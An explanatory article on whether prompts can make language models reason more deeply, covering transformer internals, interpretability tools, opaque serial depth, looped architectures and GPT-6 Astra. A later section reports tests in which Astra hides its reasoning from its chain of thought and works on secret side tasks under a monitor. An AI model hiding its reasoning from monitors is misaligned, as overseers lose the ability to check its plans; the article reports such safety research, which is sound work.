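# Can a Prompt Make a Language Model Think More Deeply? Prompt Engineering, Internal Computation and Chain of Thought

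## What the question means and how a transformer processes a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The text a user types in is the prompt, and prompt engineering means wording it to get better answers. Much of this is ordinary clarity, such as stating the task and supplying the relevant facts. Some practitioners also believe that the right instructions make a model process a question more deeply before it answers.

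A well-known prompt built on that idea was circulating by the first week of January 2025. Its author posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub under the username Maharshi-Pandya, with the title *"Contemplative reasoning" response style for LLMs like Claude and GPT-4o*. The prompt is a few hundred words long and requires "extensive contemplation (minimum 10,000 characters)" before any answer. It instructs the model to write an internal monologue in short sentences, question every assumption, backtrack often and keep reasoning indefinitely if uncertain. It includes sample phrases such as "Hmm... let me think about this..." and "Wait, that doesn't seem right..." The monologue goes between one pair of tags and the final answer between another. The prompt contains no facts about the user's problem. It is a structured prompt, meaning a long instruction that prescribes roles, stages, checks or a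 manner of thinking but does not supply the solution.

Under the prompt, one commenter pasted what the Chinese model DeepSeek produced when given these instructions without a question. The model generated its own topic, why people procrastinate, and listed one possible cause after another, from fear to sleep to diet. The same doubt ("Wait, is that the same as willpower?") and the same reply ("Not exactly") followed nearly every new cause.

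Such prompts are popular. Thinking Claude, a comparable project from November 2024, had about 17,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) two years later, according to Star History's *richards199999/Thinking-Claude*. The belief behind these prompts seems reasonable. People who slow down and check their work often do better. Models learn from human writing, in which careful working tends to come before correct answers, so an instruction to work carefully might activate whatever in the network produces careful work. Companies have encouraged the idea too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises in its *Extended thinking tips* that an explicit framework may work best when Claude has a long thinking space in which to follow each step. NVIDIA, the chip maker, goes further in its glossary entry *What Is Chain of Thought Prompting?*, which links better answers to the time a model spends processing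 information "internally".

*Contemplative LLMs*, Maharshi's post introducing the contemplation prompt, makes a more modest case. The idea came from the raw reasoning text that OpenAI had published from its model o1. Maharshi wondered whether an ordinary model could imitate that text if a prompt described its style. The monologue should help because the model works from all of it when producing the final answer, and a sentence such as "Wait, that doesn't seem right" may steer what follows toward a better path. Maharshi also warns that imitating thought guarantees nothing, and that an invented fact in the monologue will contaminate the answer. Maharshi reports that the prompt seems to help on intermediate and difficult tasks, but gives no benchmark results, and advises against using it for questions like "What is 2 + 2?".

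Others have denied that models do any hidden thinking. Anthropic's older guide, *Prompt engineering*, warned, "Without outputting its thought process, no thinking occurs!" Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes the researcher Michal Kosinski as saying that models of the GPT-3 era "cannot just internally slow down themselves". These people use "thinking" to mean different things, and it takes some knowledge of how the models work to tell which.

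Maharshi set out to imitate o1, a reasoning model. Its developers trained it, chiefly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and logic, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. According to UCSF's *Reasoning*, a university guide, the written steps become part of the model's context, from which it then produces the response. The guide calls "reasoning" and "thinking" metaphors. In August 2026 the software developer Armin Ronacher showed how this works in gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model generates the "thinking" that a chat window folds away as ordinary text between special markers, and a separate program routes that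 text into its own stream.

### From question to answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" to show how a system that only predicts text can answer questions. Before the network processes the question, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most English words are a single token. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens, and a 12-word German sentence in the same textbook becomes 27 tokens.

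The model then looks up each token's row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the token wherever it occurs. Embeddings alone don't record word order, so the network also needs each token's position. In the simplest design, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of their textbook, the network adds a second vector for "place 1", "place 2" and so on to the embedding. Newer designs include the distance between tokens in a later step. The vectors have 512 numbers in the original transformer of 2017, from which today's language models descend, and 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

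The vectors now pass up through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-3 has 96 of them and Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Every layer does two things to the vector at each position:

*o* = *x* + Attention(norm(*x*))

*h* = *o* + FeedForward(norm(*o*))

Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer, *h* is the vector that leaves it, and "norm" rescales the numbers to keep them in a manageable range. The plus signs mean that each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector at each position the residual stream. It mostly represents the token at that position in the early layers, and usually represents the token that should come next by the last layers.

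Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel, 128 in Llama 3.1 405B. For a given position, a head assigns every available position an attention weight, a share between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the given position's "query" vector matches the available position's "key" vector. The head then adds up the available positions' "value" vectors, weighted by these shares. In the example, a head at the question mark might give large weights to "Origin" and "Species".

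The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU step) and compresses the list back to its original length: FeedForward(*x*) = ReLU(*xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂. The *W*s and *b*s are numbers learned in training. They are the same for every position but differ between layers.

A transformer processes even a plain factual question in several stages across its layers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that located four of these stages at different depths. The network enriches its representation of the subject and extracts an attribute from it, then does the same for the relation that the question asks about.

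Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. During training the network has to predict each next token, and it would learn nothing if it could already see that token, so its designers set the attention weights for all later positions to zero. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". If the next words are "was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken; if they are "was too wide", "it" refers to the road. The vector at "it" is computed without access to either continuation. It may contain information about both the chicken and the road, and it doesn't change when the model reads "tired". The model can resolve the ambiguity only at "tired" or later.

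Structured prompts usually come before the question. Under this rule, the vectors at the prompt's positions are the same whatever the user goes on to ask, because the question comes later. The few hundred words of instruction about contemplation can affect the answer only when later positions draw on those vectors through attention. If the user puts the instruction after the question, the instruction's vectors can depend on the question, but the instruction can't change the question's vectors and can influence only what comes after them.

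After the last layer, the network compares the vector at the final position with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to give each token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after the opening "So long and thanks for". For the question about The Origin of Species, a good model puts most of the probability on "Charles". A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in probabilities for the next token.

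A simple procedure outside the network, called sampling, then chooses the token. It can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding unlikely candidates. Random draws can give different answers to the same prompt.

Then "Charles" is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again to produce "Darwin". It has stored the earlier tokens' keys and values in memory (the KV cache), so it computes a new column of vectors only for "Charles". It never revises the stored vectors. Each output token affects later ones because it returns as input, with its own residual stream that later positions can draw on. At roughly four characters per English token, 10,000 characters of contemplation means about 2,500 forward passes before the first word of the answer.

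### What stays fixed and what changes

A model's weights are the numbers in its layers and embedding table. They are set during training, and in ordinary use a prompt doesn't change them. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer and position for a given input, and they depend on every token up to that position.

A few worked examples in a prompt are often enough for a model to pick up a new task. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Jurafsky and Martin note that it happens without any update to the model's parameters. Kosinski said in the Stanford interview that, with a different prompt, GPT-3 suddenly solved problems it had previously failed, with no retraining and no new connections. A prompt works only through the model's activations and the text it generates, so another conversation without the prompt starts from the same weights.

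A contemplation prompt changes the model's internal computation, but so would the word "please" or an unrelated recipe placed before the question. Any earlier token changes the activations at later positions at least a little, so a difference in activations with and without the prompt is not evidence of deeper processing. It is more useful to ask what kind of change the prompt makes, and "deeper" could mean at least five kinds.

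Pan and colleagues draw a first dividing line between implicit reasoning, which takes place wholly in the activations, and explicit reasoning, which the model writes out. "Deeper" can refer to either, and on the implicit side it can refer to several things:

- More serial steps per token. The network would carry out a longer chain of operations, each of which needs the result of the one before, ahead of a single output token. Example: 200 such operations before "Charles", where the bare question would get 100.
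- Fuller use of the layers. More of the existing layers would build new features, and fewer would merely refine a prediction that the network had already formed. Example: a 96-layer model that normally settles on "Charles" by layer 50 would still be working on the question at layer 80.
- Different internal computation. The same layers would carry out another procedure. Example: for the birth year of the author of The Origin of Species, the model would retrieve Darwin and then Darwin's birth year, where it might otherwise follow a memorised link straight from the title to the year.
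- More positions to compute on. Extra tokens would give the network extra columns of vectors, whether or not the tokens have any content. Example: a prompt that has the model print a hundred dots between question and answer.
- More written steps. The model would put intermediate results into words and then work from those words. Example: it writes "Darwin wrote it, and Darwin was born in 1809" before it gives the year.

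A prompt could cause any one of these without the others. Maharshi's explanation of the contemplation prompt and Anthropic's old warning that no thinking occurs without output are both about written steps. NVIDIA's glossary uses the word "internally", which suggests a process inside the forward pass, though the technique it describes consists of writing steps out. Much of the disagreement about such prompts comes from switching between these meanings.

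### Tools for looking inside

Readers can count written steps and extra positions in the text, but they can't tell from it how the layers divide their work or which procedure they carry out. Researchers investigate this through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. The field is young, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a long survey of what it has yet to solve. Five of the field's tools matter for the question of depth.

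A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

The logit lens takes the vector from a middle layer, treats it as if it came from the last layer, and converts it into probabilities for the next token. This gives a rough picture of how a prediction forms across the layers, but it isn't always reliable because the middle layers were not trained to be read this way.

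In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes. If copying activations from the question about The Origin of Species changes the answer to a question about Moby-Dick from "Melville" to "Darwin", those activations help cause the answer.

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active "features" out of a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of voice, but these names are interpretations that need checking.

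Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. For example, researchers might add a vector they have found to separate formal from casual writing. If the output shifts accordingly, this shows that the vector can influence the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it.

The tools support different kinds of claims. Seminar slides from Imperial College London (2026) class linear probes and the logit lens as tests of correlation, separate from interventions, in which researchers alter a component and observe the effect. Minneker (2026), in the lecture *Interpretability*, makes the same distinction between probing and patching. Lens results can also have trivial explanations. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which tested a newer relative of the logit lens on a small model from 2019, found that a lens can score well on some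 measures just by predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens. Similarly, a probe for "careful reasoning" that responded strongly whenever the contemplation prompt was present might have detected only the words of the prompt. An intervention would be needed to establish whether the activations it responds to affect the answer.

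## Whether a prompt can add serial steps to one forward pass

A serial step is an operation that has to wait for the result of another. A treasure hunt has many serial steps because each clue gives the location of the next, whereas adding up a long bill has few because ten people could each add part of it at the same time. If "deeper" means more serial steps before the next token, the way a standard transformer is wired prevents a prompt from making it think more deeply.

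Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, is designed with 26 layers, and a forward pass runs each of them once, in order. A prompt only supplies the numbers that enter the first layer. It can't make the software run a layer twice or add a 27th.

A long prompt adds many layer computations, but they don't form one long chain. Every position gets its own 26 layers, so 500 tokens of instructions add 13,000 layer computations before the question begins. In layer 10, however, attention at a later position can use only what earlier positions carried into layer 10, not what they held after layer 20. Information can therefore move up at its own position, or across to a later position and up at the same time. Each crossing uses up a layer, so a path from the first word of the prompt to the prediction can cross between positions at most 26 times. At positions inside the prompt, layer 26 produces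 a prediction of the next token, which the software discards because the prompt already contains that token.

Information gets from the top of the network back to the bottom only through a generated token. Once the model has produced "Charles", it can use another 26 layers in the next pass to build on that word. A prompt that makes the model write more therefore adds serial steps by adding forward passes, an effect discussed in the later section on chain-of-thought prompting. But up to the first token of the reply, the contemplation prompt and the bare question go through the same 26 layers.

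### Counting the steps

Layers are a crude unit of serial computation because each contains many operations and designers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a more exact measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text.

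To calculate it, they describe the network as a circuit of elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, any function would count as shallow, because a huge table could list the right output for every possible input. Generated tokens count as readable, so the path ends at each of them. For an ordinary language model, the figure for a long conversation is therefore the figure for its longest single forward pass.

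Since each operation can add only two numbers, summing many numbers takes several rounds. A circuit can add 1,024 numbers in pairs to get 512 sums, add those in pairs to get 256, and finish after ten rounds. Summing *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so doubling *n* adds one round.

For Gemma 3 1B the count goes as follows:

- Looking up a token's embedding takes 19 operations.
- Each layer takes 151 operations, plus 2·log₂ of the number of positions its attention covers. Most of the 151 come from sums over the numbers in each position's vector.
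- In 22 of the 26 layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens. As log₂ 512 is 9, each of these layers takes 169 operations.
- In the other four layers, attention covers all *T* tokens of the text, so each takes 151 + 2·log₂ *T*.
- A final rescaling takes 17 operations, and scoring the vocabulary takes 12.

Depth = 19 + 22·169 + 4·(151 + 2·log₂ *T*) + 17 + 12 = 4370 + 8·log₂ *T*

The length of the text matters only in the last term. Attention sums over all the positions twice in each of four layers, once to make the attention weights add up to 1 and once to combine the value vectors, which gives the 8. The bound is 4,450 operations with 1,024 tokens and 4,490 with 32,768, the most the model accepts, an increase of less than 1%. Each doubling of the text adds eight operations, whether the extra text is an instruction to contemplate or a recipe. These operations are extra rounds of addition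 inside attention, so they don't give the network another layer of processing.

The larger models in the family follow the same pattern:

| Model | Layers | Bound at 1,024 tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,450 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,136 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,642 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,522 | 11,662 |

The largest model's bound is about 2.6 times the smallest model's. Filling the largest model's 128,000-token window raises that bound by 1.2%.

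These figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues built one circuit for each model and measured its depth. Their automatic calculator misses some shortcuts that a person would notice, and gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 4,490 by hand. The bound limits how long a chain of dependent operations could be, but the chain the model actually uses for a given question may be much shorter. The argument so far does not show whether a prompt can lengthen that chain within the limit.

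Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) published a stricter version of the definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, released in November by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its main change is that text counts as readable only if its tokens got their meanings from pre-training, the initial training on human writing and similar material, and nobody has since retrained the model to use them as a code for something else. Under this definition, neither prompting nor ordinary reinforcement learning can turn readable text into unreadable text or the reverse, even if reinforcement learning leaves the written reasoning garbled. The researchers chose this definition so that a company could calculate opaque serial depth before training a model. Prompts therefore don't affect it by definition, and this is not an experimental finding.

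Their approximation for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens is:

Depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. If the vectors have 4,000 numbers, the part in parentheses comes to 65 for a text of one token and 95 for a text of a billion tokens. A billionfold increase in length doesn't even double the depth. (The two teams allow different elementary operations, so their totals are not comparable.)

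### What a fixed depth rules out

The constant-depth threshold circuit is a standard model in complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Each gate in the circuit switches on if at least a set number of its inputs are on. The circuit may use more gates for longer inputs, within limits, but the number of levels stays the same. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith proved in 2022 that such circuits can compute anything that a transformer with an idealised form of attention can compute in one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues place this among several similar results, some of which allow the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, depending on the assumptions. All these results apply to models that answer without generating intermediate tokens.

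The results cover every possible prompt. If even a perfect instruction is placed in front of every problem, its tokens are constant inputs to the circuit, and holding some inputs constant doesn't add levels to a circuit.

Theorists think such circuits cannot solve some problems of planning under uncertainty. For example, a shopkeeper decides every morning how much stock to order without knowing how many customers will come. The best order for today depends on what leftover stock will be worth tomorrow, which depends on the day after. The natural method starts from the last day and works backwards one day at a time. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Markov decision process, and Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is among the hardest to split into parallel work. A fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem that a computer can solve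 in a reasonable number of steps. The claim that no low-depth circuit can solve it rested on widely believed conjectures when Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in March 2026.

If the claim is right, no wording will get a fixed-depth transformer to solve planning problems of every size in a single pass. The model may still be able to plan a shopkeeper's next five days, because the theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and a real model has many layers to apply to a small problem. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this, reports that they agree a bound on depth is of much use only if it is very low. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post that quotes Irving, also gives a coarser count by the researcher Fabien Roger, which puts GPT-3's forward pass at about 400 serial operations.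 Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". Irving is arguing against the idea that limited depth keeps a model's hidden reasoning safely small, and the objection has force there, but a prompt still can't raise the limit, whatever it is.

### Models that run their layers more than once

This assumes that each layer runs once per token. In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, a block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a four-layer network in which the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network performs eight layers of serial computation with only four layers of weights.

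In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues published Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They trained it with about 32 loops on average and showed that it could use 64 after training. That year, Merrill and Sabharwal showed theoretically that a transformer can work out whether two points in a graph are connected if its number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Fixed-depth transformers probably can't do this for inputs of every size. With logarithmic growth, doubling the input's length adds only a small, constant number of loops.

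Whether a prompt can add serial steps to a looped model depends on how the number of loops is set. If the developer sets it to three, the model has a fixed depth like any other, and no instruction can add a fourth loop. If the loop runs until the result settles, the number of loops depends on the input, and the wording of a prompt could change it. Sheffield and colleagues note that some designs, including that of Geiping's team, allow forward passes of variable length. The claim that a prompt can't add serial steps is false for such models.

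Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma already varies how many steps it runs, although its design is different. It starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until it becomes text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that it can take up to 48 rounds but stops early once its predictions are confident and no longer changing, usually after 12 to 16. A prompt that kept the model uncertain for longer could therefore add rounds. These might not improve the answer, since a confusingly worded question might also make the model take longer to stop.

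DiffusionGemma passes vectors as well as tokens from one round to the next. If nobody can read the vectors, the bound on its opaque serial depth at 48 rounds is 608,016, 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. Engels and colleagues found that they could replace the vectors with information about a few likely tokens per position without hurting performance. Counting those tokens as readable lowers the ratio to 1.1, which means that much of the opaque depth in the first bound was unnecessary for the model's performance.

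The length of a prompt can also matter in some looped transformers. An ordinary transformer stores keys and values separately for each layer, so a token's early layers can't use the results of an earlier token's late layers. Some looped designs save memory by reusing the storage across loops. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) describes a model with ten loops and storage for five, in which the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. When the next token goes through its first loop, it picks up the result of the previous token's sixth, and its later loops can carry the work further. The chain gets longer with every token, although no token gets more than ten loops. In such a model, a longer prompt would allow more serial steps before the answer, but so would the same number of filler tokens.

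Older recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward, have the same property. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth of these networks grows in proportion to the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Some current models, such as Kimi K3, include some layers that also carry a hidden state. According to Sheffield and colleagues, these layers increase the depth only moderately, because the same output can be calculated in far fewer serial steps.

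### GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*) explained in Fortune that looping can save computing power but leaves no text to inspect between loops. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the computational depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

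Pachocki argued that depth matters more than how a developer obtains it. Sixty layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. His statement only puts a limit on the total depth. It gives no number of loops, and neither it nor Kahn's report specifies whether that number is fixed. Pachocki promised more details later, but in November Sheffield and colleagues still wrote only that "some reporting suggests" a looped design.

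Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors, objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. The developer would control that dial. None of these statements gives users a reason to think that asking Astra to think deeply can make it loop more.

Astra can solve unusually hard problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model this way on competition mathematics. The institute measured a time horizon, the difficulty, in minutes, at which a model solves half the problems. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6, though the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. MBaert found a smaller gap on chains of arithmetic done without writing. Astra managed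 chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and about three times as long on versions designed to block statistical shortcuts.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from extra depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that the time horizon doubles with each 1.3-fold increase in layers, but warns that the experiments had several confounders. On that estimate, Astra's 8.6-fold gain would correspond to about 2.3 times as many layers. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. That range is consistent with the estimate, but loops probably add less than new layers do, and better training could produce the same gain at the same depth. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes models' growing ability without written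 reasoning to better pre-training. In either case, OpenAI built the ability into the model before users prompted it.

This ability has a downside for safety. Companies read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI reports that this works substantially less well with Astra than with earlier models. Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra has also become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain this improvement. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the loss of monitorability to more capable models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Sheffield and colleagues consider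 the cause unclear but think greater depth could be a significant part of it.

In one test, OpenAI asked Astra which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse", and instructed it not to reason about the question in its chain of thought and to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and then answered correctly. The instruction changed what Astra wrote about, and Astra evidently didn't need to write about the question to answer it. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same instruction, went on discussing the question. Astra followed instructions of this general kind in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

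OpenAI also gave Astra harder mathematics problems, which take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly while doing a programming job. Astra could solve them, but it still had to write out its reasoning for problems of this length, and a monitor that saw its chain of thought and its actions caught it every time.

### Choosing among experts

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The router bases its choice on the token's current vector, so a prompt can change which experts run and might therefore seem able to call up more thinking.

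Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse a model of this type with 28 layers and 64 experts in each layer. Eight experts per layer run for any given token, which allows more than four billion combinations in each layer. These eight process the same vector in parallel, and the layer adds up their results. Whichever experts the router selects, the token goes through 28 layers.

The design can affect the model's depth, although the evidence on the direction is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their automatic calculator to get a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that mixtures of experts are likely to be shallower. But Gemma 3 12B also has 20 more layers and wider vectors, and they measured it on a far longer text. Engels and colleagues later found the opposite ordering for two Gemma 4 models, with a bound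 of 21,235 for the mixture of experts and 13,750 for the larger model that isn't one. Both calculations depend on the model's design and the length of the text, not on what the prompt asks.

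## How much of their depth models use

A prompt can't add layers to an ordinary transformer, but it might make the model use more of the layers it has. Whether it can depends on how much multi-step work already fits into one forward pass and whether models use more layers for questions that need them.

### Finding one fact through another

Researchers often use two-hop questions to study how models work through several steps without writing them out. In these questions, a model has to find one fact before it can look up the next. To complete "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it has to identify Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then retrieve his mother's name.

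*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that looked for these steps inside the network. Yang and colleagues found that models identify the linking entity (here Stevie Wonder) internally, but found weaker evidence that they go on to use it. Biran and colleagues located the linking entity in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. They also copied vectors from late layers back into earlier ones so that the network could process them again, which corrected up to 66% of the models' wrong answers. In those cases, the model had apparently identified the singer only after the vector had passed the layers that could supply the mother's name.

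A model that correctly names the mother of a song's singer may not have identified the singer first, because it may have seen the song and the mother's name together in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts without writing out the steps 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

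Models can also fail for reasons other than running out of layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught models invented facts and then asked questions that required two of them. The models couldn't combine two facts they had learned separately, even when the researchers forced the network to store them in the right order across its layers. The models succeeded if one of the facts came from pre-training, or if both appeared in the same training document or prompt.

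Larger models from the following years still make many mistakes on such questions. Brauer and colleagues tested two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with no written reasoning. Asked for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, the models were right 61% and 69% of the time. When they had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, they managed 21% and 27%. On a three-hop test by Ryan Greenblatt, which Brauer and colleagues also cite, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 18%. (Some of these scores rise when meaningless tokens follow the question, an effect that a later section covers.)

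Brauer and colleagues also applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 as it solved 500 small systems of equations, in which each value depends on the one before. The intermediate values appeared at the position where the model had to answer, with earlier values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. The model can evidently order the steps of a calculation through its layers, although it solved only 31% of these problems.

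### How far newer models get

GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, Subramani (September 2026) compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 mostly new questions. Subramani told both models to give the answer as their first token and checked that neither had used hidden reasoning tokens.

Four of the questions end in the same way. The model has to work out which inventor gave a city's airport its name, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Only the description of the city changes:

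| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain of facts it has to find gets longer. Naming Ulm instead of describing it as Einstein's birthplace made Astra about three times as likely to be right, since it had one fewer fact to find. A prompt can therefore help a model within its fixed depth by supplying an intermediate fact, which the contemplation prompt doesn't do.

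Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question. It also can't show that Astra makes fuller use of an ordinary stack of layers, because OpenAI has looped part of Astra's architecture, as Kahn reported. Subramani suspects that looping helps a great deal, perhaps because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Biran and colleagues gave their models a similar second chance by copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones.

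A broader measure is the no-reasoning time horizon, which the UK AI Security Institute also used for Astra. Researchers fit a curve to a model's success rate against the time people need to solve each problem, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. On Think Fast, a set of problems used for this purpose, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes. The Think Fast team had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team's post from September 2026, puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

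The range is wide because the test had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the curve fitted to those with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The team thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that would take people between two and 96 hours. They assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One reader objected that the data didn't support this assumption. The team replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that other plausible choices gave estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The estimate depends heavily on these choices, but the improvement over GPT-5.5 doesn't. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 solved 39%.

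How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many serial steps it needs. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and over two hours on a test of spotting sabotage in another AI's actions. It followed chains of up to ten hops perfectly on the team's lookup task, but often failed Subramani's hardest questions. Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts could answer those in under two minutes.

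### Measuring effective depth

These tests measure how much a model can do in one pass, but not how many layers it needs to do it. Effective depth is the number of layers that build new features rather than refine a prediction the network has already formed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for the boundary between these two kinds of layers in several ways, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as it processed ten grade-school mathematics problems.

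They began with what each layer adds to the residual stream. Relative to the size of the stream, the additions dropped sharply near the middle of the network. Their direction changed there too. To measure direction, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

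*x* is what the layer adds, and *y* is the stream it adds to. A value near zero suggests that the layer is writing a new feature, a negative value suggests that it is erasing an existing one, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening an existing one. In much of the first half of the network, the layers erased features. Around the middle, they switched quite suddenly to strengthening them.

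Next, the researchers skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half disrupted the computations of later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on the tokens that followed, but it changed the prediction for the current token. Using the logit lens, the researchers also found that the network's provisional predictions started to resemble its final one at about the halfway point. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token, through many small changes that don't build on one another.

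These adjustments still help. Across 132 open models, deeper ones generally performed better, even after the researchers accounted for other aspects of size. But the extra layers may not compute anything new. When the researchers tried to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

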